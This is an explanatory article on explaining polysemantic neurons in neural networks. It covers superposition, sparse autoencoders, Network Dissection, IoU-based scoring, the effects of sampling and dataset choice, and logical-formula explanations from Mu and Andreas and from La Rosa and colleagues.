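# Explaining neurons that respond to several concepts: logical formulas and language-model descriptions

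## Neurons that respond to several concepts, and what it means to explain one

An artificial neural network consists of many small computing units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the units before it, forms a weighted sum and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to produce a number called its activation. Training sets the weights, so nobody decides in advance what a given neuron will respond to, and researchers have to find out afterwards. GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has more than 300,000 neurons, so doing this by hand is slow. Two families of methods automate it. One builds a logical formula out of labelled concepts, such as "water or river, but not blue". The other has a language model write a description in ordinary words, and scores the description by how well it predicts the neuron's activations. Both have difficulty because many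 neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the neurons that researchers usually study are in the feed-forward blocks. These blocks process each token (a word or a piece of a word) separately, so each neuron has one activation per token. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, treat such a neuron as firing when its activation is positive. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image, which produces a grid of activations that shows roughly where the neuron responds.

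A concept is a property that an input either has or lacks. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, write it as a function C(x) that equals 1 when the input x is an instance of the concept and 0 otherwise. In one of their examples, unit 483 of ResNet-18, an image network trained to recognise scenes, responds to stretches of water, mostly where the water is not blue. For text, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, discuss a GPT-2 XL neuron that a later OpenAI model, GPT-4, described as responding to four-digit years. The neuron is active on "1959" in a sentence about Castro taking power in Cuba.

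A concept need not have a name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allows for units of information that a network uses repeatedly but that people have no word for. Automatic explanations can describe such concepts only indirectly, because they are built from existing labels or words.

### Polysemantic neurons

Some neurons match a single concept. InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, has neurons for curves at a particular angle and a neuron for dog heads seen from any side. But another neuron, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share a subtle visual property, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, generated images that excite the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common feature.

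A polysemantic neuron responds to two or more concepts that people regard as unrelated. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that neuroscientists call the same property in the brain "mixed selectivity". In a small transformer language model trained for *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on the image model ResNet50, in which one neuron responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

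How common polysemantic neurons are depends on the network and on who is judging. Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 neurons in their scene network and judged 31% polysemantic. Each polysemantic neuron may respond to only a few separate concepts. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) grouped the image patches that most excite each neuron in one layer. For most neurons whose patches could be split, these formed two or three groups.

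A judgement that two concepts are unrelated can be wrong. One neuron in the scene network responds to cradles, buses and fire escapes, which all have vertical rails, a property for which the dataset had no label. In text, a neuron that is active on "bank" in sentences about both money and rivers may seem to represent two concepts when it only detects the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested this on GPT-2. Of the neurons that detect a particular word form, 67.3% did not distinguish between the word's senses, and only 0.1% were selective for one sense. Standard measures of polysemanticity flag mostly neurons like these, so a high score is weak evidence that a neuron mixes meanings.

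### Why concepts share neurons

The leading explanation for why neurons respond to several concepts is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A layer with n neurons turns every input into a point in n-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron, and a concept can correspond to any direction in that space. At most n directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number that fit grows exponentially with n if they only need to be nearly at right angles.

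Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to understand fully. They trained one to store five concepts of differing importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a direction each, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so the concepts interfere: one present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbour. A nonlinear step can filter out small false readings, and rare concepts seldom occur together. But each neuron is an axis, and five directions cannot all lie along two axes, so a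 neuron's activation mixes several concepts.

A neuron can become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with a single neuron that is either on or off, and data with four equally common concepts, A, B, C and D, that never occur together. Each concept predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network can predict A's token with certainty but must otherwise spread its probability evenly over three tokens, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always spreads its probability over two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for both. Polysemantic neurons alone therefore do not prove superposition, which Barez and colleagues still treat as a hypothesis in large language models.

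If concepts do lie along directions, one can search for the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained for that purpose. It takes a layer's list of activations x and rebuilds it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction learned in training, and each f is the strength of that direction on the current input. A penalty during training keeps most of the f's at zero. Each direction, together with its strength, is a sparse-autoencoder feature. Bricken and colleagues broke 512 neurons into 4,096 features this way. One of the authors then rated neurons and features without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form even a guess at what it represented, while the median rating for features was 12, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. A feature gives one number per token,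 as a neuron does, so the same methods can describe it and score the description, and much of the recent evidence about scoring comes from features. They have problems of their own. Feldhus and Kopf point to 2025 results in which simple linear classifiers outperformed them, and Barez and colleagues warn that many may play no causal role in the model.

### Network Dissection

The starting point for labelling single neurons automatically is a method for image networks, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues set out in *Network Dissection* (2017). They assembled Broden, a collection of images in which labels mark more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, most of them pixel by pixel. The method then runs as follows:

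1. Record the neuron's activation at every position in every image, and find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the places above the threshold. The neuron now has a yes-or-no mask, like the mask for a concept.
3. Compare the neuron's mask with the mask of every concept, over the whole dataset, and keep the concept that matches best.

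The measure of match is intersection over union, or IoU, also known as Jaccard similarity:

IoU = (places where neuron and concept are both present) / (places where either is present)

IoU runs from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for a perfect match. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a small example with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three. The label "dog" fits two pictures, and the neuron is active on both. The neuron is also active on the cat, so there are three pictures where the label fits or the neuron is active, and the IoU is 2/3.

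Two other measures use the same count. Precision is the share of inputs named by a description that also activate the neuron. Recall is the share of inputs activating the neuron that the description also names.

| Description | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 of 2 (1) | 2 of 3 (0.67) | 2 of 3 (0.67) |
| cat | 1 of 1 (1) | 1 of 3 (0.33) | 1 of 3 (0.33) |
| pet | 3 of 3 (1) | 3 of 3 (1) | 3 of 3 (1) |
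| animal | 3 of 6 (0.5) | 3 of 3 (1) | 3 of 6 (0.5) |

For a neuron that responds to pets, the descriptions "dog" and "pet" have the same precision, and "animal" and "pet" have the same recall. IoU distinguishes both pairs because 1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1, so it never exceeds the lower of the two. Precision and recall are easy to swap, because here the description is the prediction and the neuron's activity is the truth, while someone who thinks of the neuron as a dog detector would reverse these roles.

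Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for a concept when the IoU passed 0.04. This cutoff is stricter than it seems, because the threshold on activations limits the neuron's mask to about 0.5% of all positions, which keeps scores low. If water covers 5% of positions, a neuron whose mask falls entirely on water has an IoU of at most 0.1. Among the neurons that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, human raters found 71% of the method's labels descriptive, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer, they found 37% of the method's labels descriptive.

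Another experiment bears on whether single neurons are worth labelling. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated that last layer's 256-dimensional space, which mixes the neurons together but loses no information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Individual neurons therefore line up with human concepts far better than arbitrary directions do, even if many line up with several concepts or with none. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) emphasizes that even in ResNet, the most interpretable network tested, only a small fraction of neurons passed the 0.04 mark for any concept.

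The method has two limits that matter for polysemantic neurons. Bau and colleagues noted that one neuron might detect several concepts, but they kept only each neuron's top label. The method also cannot use a concept as an explanation if it is missing from Broden, however well it fits.

### Three claims an explanation can make

Saying that a neuron "represents years" can mean that it is active whenever a year appears, that it is active only when a year appears, or that the model uses its activation to process years. Precision measures how often the neuron is active when the concept is present, and recall measures how often the concept is present when the neuron is active. The GPT-2 XL year neuron sometimes makes both kinds of error. It is inactive on "2003" in one test sentence, and it is active on part of a sentence about revamping a website.

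Both of these claims are correlational, so one can check them by collecting inputs and looking at activations. The claim that the model uses the neuron is causal. Huang and colleagues distinguish in the same way between information that is encoded and information that is used. A neuron might be active on every year in a text while the later layers take the year from somewhere else, and collecting more examples would not reveal this. To test the causal claim, one has to intervene on the activation and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

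Bricken and colleagues ran all three checks on a sparse-autoencoder feature for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, roughly 600 times its base rate. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% at high activations. The feature is less reliable at detecting all Arabic script. In a handful of random examples, it missed the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, five times, and a different feature was active in exactly those places. When they set the feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic script, so the causal claim also held.

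Researchers cannot assume such agreement. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) observe in *Mechanistic?* that sparse autoencoders need the same resource-intensive causal checks as the older work on single neurons. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if changing its activation affects the model's behaviour on both concepts, which is a stricter standard than most of the literature applies. The images that Olah and colleagues generated for the cat-and-car neuron show what activates it, but not what the network does with the signal.

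## Why a single label misses part of a neuron's behaviour

A correct label can still leave out most of what a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron is active on k concepts that never occur together, each with N inputs, and on nothing else. A label for one of these concepts covers N inputs, all of which activate the neuron, so precision is 1. The neuron is active on kN inputs, so recall is 1/k. IoU is also 1/k, because the label covers no inputs outside those kN. The best single label has an IoU of 0.5 with two concepts and 0.2 with five. If the concepts differ in size, the best label is the one for the largest, and its IoU equals that concept's share of the active inputs.

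A broader label that covers all k concepts raises recall to 1. But if it also names M inputs on which the neuron is silent, precision and IoU both fall to kN/(kN + M). For a neuron with three concepts of 100 inputs each, the options compare as follows:

| Label | Inputs named | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the three concepts | 100 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| All three, joined by OR | 300 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
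| Broader label, 300 silent inputs | 600 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Broader label, 900 silent inputs | 1,200 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

The broader label has the higher IoU as long as M is below k(k − 1)N, which is 600 here. With 500 silent inputs, its IoU is 0.375, which is still higher, although the neuron is silent on most of the inputs the label covers.

Real neurons often look like this. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) inspected 50 random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's 2024 model, and found them typically active in several unrelated contexts. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) searched Pythia, a family of open language models, for neurons that detect two-word phrases such as "social security". Many neurons separated a phrase almost perfectly from other word pairs that contained one of its words, but on a much wider range of text, the same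 neurons were active on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. For such a neuron, the phrase is a label with high precision and low recall, as in the first row of the table.

### Which activation levels to explain

The arithmetic assumes that we know every input that activates the neuron. In practice, an explainer is given a few dozen inputs, usually the ones that activate the neuron most strongly. Suppose a neuron's activation is between 8 and 10 for pictures of snow and between 3 and 5 for pictures of dogs. If the dataset contains 1,000 pictures of snow, the top 1,000 pictures all show snow. An explainer given only these will not mention dogs, however capable it is.

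Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found such a neuron in the image classifier ResNet-50. It responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Not every polysemantic neuron separates its concepts this way. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compares two polysemantic neurons in GPT-2, one whose concepts occupy partly separate ranges of activation and one whose ranges overlap completely. Top examples are more likely to reveal both concepts when the ranges overlap completely, but one has to check examples with lower activations to know whether they do.

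The lower activations also affect what the network does. Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. They measured a neuron's total effect by adding up the size of every change, helpful or harmful. On average, the 100 images that activated a neuron most, out of 50,000, accounted for only 1.5% of this total, though that is more than the 0.2% they would account for if every image contributed equally. The half of the images that activated the neuron most accounted for 77%. Lower activations can influence the output, however, without each having a meaning that a label could capture.

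One common way to choose examples is to take a fixed number that activate the neuron most, known as top-k selection. This becomes stricter as the dataset grows. The top 20 tokens are one in 15 million in a dataset of 300 million tokens, but one in 500 million in a dataset of 10 billion. Gurnee and colleagues saw the effect in a Pythia neuron. On 300 million tokens from the Pile, a large corpus of mixed text, the neuron was active on many unrelated word sequences. On 10 billion tokens from another part of the Pile, 16 of the top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only those 20 examples might label it a neuron for a German word.

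A percentile threshold, such as the top 0.5% in Network Dissection, keeps the same share of activations whatever the size of the dataset, but it misses any concept whose activations all fall below it. Lowering the threshold, or choosing a larger k, includes a broader range of activation strengths. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the concepts in polysemantic image neurons, recommends this to capture a wider variety of concepts.

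The remaining option is to sample from the whole range of nonzero activations. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compared this with using top examples on more than 500 sparse-autoencoder features. One model wrote a description of each feature from 40 short texts, and a second model used the description to judge which of 200 texts activated the feature. The second model's median accuracy was 74% with descriptions based on the whole range, 72% with descriptions based on top examples, and 51% with a random description.

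The difference is much larger for some individual features, and including weaker activations can make a description either better or worse. One feature is active on "buffer", but also on "buff" and "Buffy". Given only the top examples, the explainer described only buffers, and accuracy was 74%. Given examples from the whole range, it included the other words, and accuracy was 93%. For another feature, the top examples led to a description about food, with 89% accuracy, while the wider sample led to a vague description about prepositions, articles and words for possession, with 54% accuracy.

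Recent work often combines top examples with examples from across the activation range. For each feature, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explainer up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. The choice of test examples matters too. Paulo and colleagues point out that their comparison would not have revealed the narrow descriptions if they had tested only on the strongest activations. The widely used top-and-random sampling also favours strong activations.

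Choosing inputs at random, regardless of activation, doesn't solve the problem because most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in one input out of 1,000, a random sample of 100 inputs has a 90% chance of containing no instance of it. When Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) ask people to check descriptions in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, they choose inputs more often if the neuron is strongly active and an image model that takes little compute predicts that the concept is present. They then give those inputs less weight so that the estimate stays correct. This method needs about 30 times fewer labels than random sampling for the same accuracy.

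### Which dataset to use

Even a sample from the whole range can only show concepts that the dataset contains. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), they report that a neuron can appear to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. The texts that activate it most can suggest one concept in one dataset and a different concept in another, so a researcher who uses only one dataset may find a simple concept and have no reason to suspect the others.

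Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the geometry of BERT's embedding space, in which the model represents text as points, and to common text corpora, which cover only narrow slices of possible English sentences. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the conflicting results to "subtle polysemanticity", which may be right for many neurons. But Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same effect for linear combinations of activations, so describing a direction instead of a single neuron does not by itself avoid the illusion.

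The Pythia neuron with the German words shows that the illusion can also occur in newer models. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the risk is lower for neurons that promote one particular next token, and for corpora as varied as the Pile. Every set of top examples in that paper came from at least two parts of the Pile. Counting sources is easy, but two sources are only weak evidence of variety, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. *NeuronScope* (2026), a method for describing polysemantic neurons, pools strongly activating texts from chatbot conversations and web pages, so concepts from either source at least have a chance to appear.

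A neuron in an image network can also get different labels depending on the dataset used to label it. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, ran Network Dissection on one scene classifier with two parts of the Broden collection, ADE20k and Pascal. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels by the paper's main count, and 69 by the count in its appendix. One neuron was labelled a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal. The images in the two datasets differ. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20k images, and Pascal's bedrooms tend to have a person or an animal on the bed.

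Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt that polysemantic neurons explain the disagreement, because only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the usual IoU threshold of 0.04 for both concepts. This test may underestimate the number of polysemantic neurons. A neuron that responds to dogs is very unlikely to pass the threshold for "dog" on a dataset with almost no dogs, because most of its strong activations there will be on something else.

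Writing test inputs is one way to overcome the limits of a corpus. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an automated agent that places candidate tokens in short template sentences and records which ones activate a sparse-autoencoder feature. Neuronpedia, a public database of such features, held 45 example texts for one feature, most containing the English word "the". The agent found 22 activating tokens that appeared in none of these texts. Together with related forms in Italian, French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew, these tokens suggested that the feature responds to expressions of location in many languages.

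The corpus also determines which features one can describe. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in a large dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, were never active in 10 million tokens of web text. In the Pile, which is closer to the data used to train the autoencoder, the figure was 1%. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) notes that this introduces a small selection bias into comparisons between methods. For the features that were active, the choice of corpus barely changed the median score, but the descriptions could still disagree because each may be accurate only for its own corpus.

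### What can look like polysemanticity

When several labels each fit a neuron part of the time, the neuron may be responding to one broad concept that the label set lacks, rather than being polysemantic. An example is the neuron for cradles, buses and fire escapes, which all have vertical rails. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that looked like an almost perfect detector of scientific paper titles, but by raw count, titles made up less than half of its activations and section headings made up the rest. They also found neurons that seemed to detect the names of particular kinds of athlete. When they averaged the activation for every token in the vocabulary, most of these neurons responded to words about a sport in general, and the "hockey player" neuron appeared to respond to Canada.

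Precision and recall cannot distinguish a neuron that detects one feature shared by several objects from a truly polysemantic neuron, because in both cases a label for one of the objects has high precision and low recall. Testing the neuron on new inputs can. Suppose a neuron is active on cradles, buses and fire escapes. If it detects vertical rails, it should also be active on a railing that belongs to none of these objects, and inactive on a bus photographed so that no rails are visible. If it responds to the three objects separately, it should be inactive on the railing and active on the bus.

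Some neurons remain hard to classify even after such checks. One neuron in the largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues studied is active on all passive verbs, on neighbouring prepositions and on some past participles. The neuron could be responding to several concepts, or to one grammatical category that the model uses but linguists have not named.

The opposite mistake is to overlook a narrow concept that depends on context. Another Pythia neuron is active on the word "return" only in code written in Go. A list of its top tokens could look like unrelated words, although they all come from Go code. One can test for this by changing the context while keeping the word fixed, then changing the word while keeping the context fixed. If the activation follows the context, one concept is enough to explain it. A neuron can also become more specific as its activation rises. *Towards a fuller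 understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) describes one neuron in a scene classifier that responds to streets in more and more specific settings, and another whose labels at different activation levels are unrelated (windmill, closet and amusement park).

Noise can also make a neuron appear to respond to concepts when it doesn't. La Rosa and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and found a label for each. They judged about 85% of neurons polysemantic over the full range, whereas Mu and Andreas had found 31% at the highest activations. But 93% of the labels in the lowest range were generic ones such as "black or blue or grey", as were 37% in the next range. Untrained networks produced the same kind of label in every range. Since an untrained network has learned no concepts, a label that also appears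 there is not evidence of what a neuron has learned. Part of the rise from 31% to 85% may therefore be noise. Another check is to find a label on one half of the data and test it on the other half, where a label that only fits chance activations should fail.

The evidence that a neuron is polysemantic is stronger if fresh examples of each concept activate it, inputs with only the suspected shared property do not, and the result holds across contexts. It is harder to show that a neuron responds to only one concept. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that is active on French text and seems to have no other role, but it also responds to French names in non-French text. It could respond to something else so rare that random samples and averages would miss it. They suggest looking at its strongest activations in collections of text that are unlikely to contain much French.

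## Finding a logical formula for a neuron

If a neuron responds to several concepts, an explanation can name more than one. In 2020, Mu and Andreas extended Network Dissection, which finds the best single label for each neuron, to formulas that join labels with AND, OR and NOT. For example, a neuron that responds to water that is not blue gets the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Because every term refers to labelled data, one can compute exactly where a formula holds and how well it matches the neuron, whereas a person or a model must first interpret a description in ordinary words.

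### How the search works

The search needs a neuron, a dataset and labels that mark where each concept is present. It has four steps:

1. Turn the activations into a yes-or-no mask. For images, the mask marks the neuron's top 0.5% of activations, as in Network Dissection. For text, it marks every input with an activation above zero.
2. Compute the IoU between this mask and every single concept, and keep the ten concepts that score highest.
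3. Extend each of these ten formulas by one concept, using OR, AND or AND NOT. Compute the IoU of every extended formula and keep the best ten.
4. Repeat step 3 until the formulas reach a maximum length, counted in concepts, and return the formula with the highest IoU.

Keeping only the best few candidates at each step is called beam search. The images that Mu and Andreas used have labels for 1,105 concepts, which allow more than 12 billion three-concept formulas, counting different orders separately. That is too many to score one by one. A beam search that keeps ten formulas scores only about 33,000 at each step.

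A small example shows what the search can find and what it can miss. Suppose a neuron is active at 100 places. Concept A covers 50 of them, plus 350 places where the neuron is inactive. Concept B covers only the other 50 active places. Concept C covers the 50 active places in A, but none of A's inactive places and nothing in B.

| Formula | Places covered | Active places covered | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
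| A | 400 | 50 | 50/450 = 0.11 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50/100 = 0.50 |
| A OR B | 450 | 100 | 100/450 = 0.22 |
| A AND C | 50 | 50 | 50/100 = 0.50 |
| (A AND C) OR B | 100 | 100 | 100/100 = 1 |

If the dataset has no label for C, the search returns B. The neuron is active wherever B occurs, but this formula leaves out A, which accounts for half of the neuron's activity. "A OR B" covers all of the activity but scores less than half as much as B, because A includes 350 places where the neuron is inactive. With a label for C, a formula can restrict A to the places where the neuron is active and match the neuron perfectly. For example, A might be tables and C dining rooms.

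The search builds formulas from left to right, so it can find "(A AND C) OR B" only if A or C is among the ten concepts it keeps in step 2. A scores only 0.11, and C also scores low if it covers many places elsewhere in the dataset. If ten other concepts score higher than both, the search drops A and C and cannot return to them.

Suppose a formula has an IoU of I/U, and adding a concept with OR covers i more active places and e more silent ones. The new IoU is (I + i)/(U + e), which is higher than before only if i/e is greater than I/U. In the example, adding A to B fails this test because 50/350, or 0.14, is less than 0.50. Removing a concept with AND NOT raises the IoU if the ratio of active to silent places in the removed part is below the current IoU.

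The worse a formula fits, therefore, the easier it is to improve its score by adding a concept with OR. At an IoU of 0.06, which is typical for a single label in an image network, adding any concept with OR improves the score if the neuron is active at more than about 6% of the newly covered places. Chance alone would give 0.5%, so such a concept has some connection to the neuron, but the neuron can be inactive at about 94% of those places.

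### Formulas for an image network

Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of their scene network. The mean IoU was 0.059 with single labels and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. Allowing more than ten concepts raised it only a little further.

For some neurons, a longer formula corrects the single label. The best single label for neuron 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula has an IoU of 0.17. It includes bullrings, pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and badminton courts, among others, but excludes football fields. The neuron detects sports fields in general, and "bullring" was only the best-fitting single label.

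Mu and Andreas list formulas for other neurons without selecting the best cases. The table shows five of them, with the authors' own reading of each neuron:

| Neuron | Best single label | Formula with three concepts | IoU at length 1, 3 and 10 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | vineyard | vineyard OR orchard OR corn field | 0.057, 0.127, 0.133 | fields of plants |
| 12 | dining room | (dining room AND table) OR fire escape | 0.042, 0.072, 0.085 | polysemantic |
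| 21 | bookcase | bookcase OR fire station OR book | 0.063, 0.098, 0.116 | polysemantic |
| 24 | fireplace | fireplace OR buffet OR pulpit | 0.053, 0.058, 0.060 | polysemantic |
| 32 | red | fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring | 0.045, 0.058, 0.069 | red things |

The formula for neuron 12 has the same structure as the example with A, B and C. "Dining room" is a label for whole scenes, so it covers walls, floors and chairs as well as tables. Adding "AND table" restricts the match to the tables in those scenes, and "OR fire escape" adds a second, apparently unrelated concept.

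The authors inspected 128 neurons and judged that 88 of them (69%) had each learned a meaningful combination of concepts. They judged the other 31% polysemantic. The 88 neurons fell into three groups. For 50, the words in the formula were related, as with types of bathroom. For another 28, the words looked unrelated but the images shared a visual property, such as vertical rails. The remaining 10 responded to a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as water that is not blue.

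These figures depend on people having looked at the images. Someone who read only the formulas might have called the 28 neurons in the second group polysemantic too, which would have raised the polysemantic share from 31% to 53%.

Formulas also distinguish neurons that have the same single label. Fifteen neurons in the layer were labelled "pool table", and only 42% of the single labels belonged to just one neuron. With three concepts, 97% of the formulas were unique, and with ten concepts, all were unique. Mu and Andreas take this as evidence that the neurons are specialised. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because with billions of possible formulas, two neurons that differ only by noise would probably get different ones.

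### Formulas for a language model

The second network that Mu and Andreas studied performs natural language inference. It takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the premise as implying the hypothesis, contradicting it or doing neither ("neutral"). The network is a bidirectional LSTM, a design that was common before transformers. Mu and Andreas used 10,000 sentence pairs to look for formulas for the 1,024 neurons in its last hidden layer.

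An input here is a sentence pair, so the concepts describe sentences. Each of the 2,000 most common words gives two concepts, one for its presence in the premise and one for its presence in the hypothesis. Parts of speech work the same way. Four more concepts record how many words the sentences share. An added operator stands for the five words closest in meaning to a given word, so one term can cover "couch" and its near-synonyms.

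Many of the resulting formulas are simple rules about words. One neuron is active when "man" is in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and it pushes the network towards "contradiction". Another is active when the hypothesis contains words such as "sitting", "eating" or "sleeping", and a third when the two sentences share most of their words. Earlier research had found that inference models rely on shortcuts like these, and the formulas locate some of them in individual neurons.

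A formula can have a high IoU and still be uninformative. Neuron 473 has an IoU of 0.586, several times higher than almost any neuron in the image network, but the authors classed it as unclear. Its formula requires a noun in the premise and excludes hypotheses with "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". Nearly every premise contains a noun, so the formula describes most of the dataset. A formula that is true of every input would have an IoU of 0.6 for any neuron active on 60% of inputs. Image neurons cannot reach high scores this way, because their masks cover only 0.5% of places. IoUs from the language and image networks are therefore not comparable.

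Mu and Andreas then asked whether a network performs better when its easily explained neurons are active. For each neuron, they measured the network's accuracy on the inputs that activate that neuron, then correlated this accuracy with IoU across neurons. In the image network, the correlation was 0.31, so the network tended to be more accurate when neurons with well-fitting formulas were active. In the language network, the correlation was −0.60, so accuracy tended to be lower when such neurons were active.

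They attribute the difference to the roles the labels play. Objects and their parts are relevant to recognising a scene, so a neuron that matches them is probably useful. The presence of a few words seldom settles whether one sentence implies another, so a neuron that matches a simple word rule has probably learned a shortcut. This is plausible, but the correlations do not establish it. Some neurons may be active on harder inputs, where accuracy would be low whatever the neuron contributes. The results do show that IoU alone is not a valid measure of how good a neuron is for the task.

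### Copy-paste examples

If a formula is right, we should be able to use it to change what the network does. In both networks, the neurons that Mu and Andreas explained feed into the final layer, so the weight between a neuron and a class indicates how strongly the neuron supports that class. They looked for neurons that had a large weight for a class but a formula that seemed irrelevant to it, then edited inputs by hand to match the formula.

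One neuron that supports "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". Another neuron, which responds to water that is not blue, supports "swimming hole", and colouring the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto". If the pasted object is too small, the prediction usually stays the same. The igloo changed the prediction at most sizes and positions, but pasting a cradle into a picture of a street to get "fire escape" was less reliable.

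The same approach worked on text. The network correctly classified "The ladies are cooking" as implied by a premise about three women preparing a meal. Adding "Nobody but" before this hypothesis makes the correct answer neutral, but the network predicted "contradiction", as expected from a neuron that responds to "nobody" and supports that class. Adding a couch to a hypothesis about women around a table had the same effect.

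These experiments show that the formulas can predict the network's mistakes, which a good IoU alone does not show. The experiments do not show that the neuron causes the mistakes, because they change the input instead of the neuron. Pasting an igloo into a picture alters the activations of many neurons, any of which could be responsible for the new prediction.

The blue water example also changed the predictions of other networks trained on the same scenes, which do not contain the neuron. Mu and Andreas conclude that the networks had all learned a bias in the training data. This is a useful finding about the data, but it means that the effect can occur without this particular neuron. To isolate the neuron's role, one could paste in the igloo while holding the neuron at its original activation. If the prediction still changed, the neuron was not needed. Mu and Andreas also warn against treating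 the formulas as causal proof that a network encodes a concept.

### Formulas for weaker activations

A formula for the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations misses weaker activations. It also treats every place above the threshold alike, so unlike a weighted sum of concepts, it cannot express that the neuron responds more strongly to one concept than to another. In 2023, La Rosa and colleagues introduced Clustered Compositional Explanations, which address both problems by giving each neuron several formulas.

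The method collects all of a neuron's nonzero activations and divides them into five ranges with k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping nearby values. For each range, it makes a mask of the places where the activation falls in that range and searches for the best formula of up to three concepts. A neuron might then have different formulas for weak and strong activations. Using ten or fifteen ranges added little, because fewer than 30% of the labels were new and many were repeated from one range to the next.

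The original procedure took about an hour per search, so five searches per neuron would have been slow. La Rosa and colleagues sped it up by estimating the highest IoU a candidate formula could have from the sizes and positions of its concepts, and skipping the candidate if this estimate was too low. This reduced the number of formulas to score in full from about 40,000 per neuron to 129, and the search time to less than two minutes. Because the estimate is never below the true IoU, the faster search returns the same result as the original beam search.

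Two large masks can have a high IoU by chance. If a neuron's mask covers a third of all places and an unrelated formula's mask covers half, their IoU is 0.25 by chance. The mean IoU was 0.27 in the lowest range of activations and fell steadily to 0.09 in the highest, but this does not show that weak activations are easier to explain. Most formulas in the lowest range were the generic lists of colours that untrained networks also produce, and they score well because both masks are large.

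Activations are generic because they are close to zero, not because they are the lowest. In the tested layer of DenseNet-161, an image network, activations can be negative, so the values near zero fall in the middle range, where 95% of the formulas were generic. The most negative activations usually had specific formulas.

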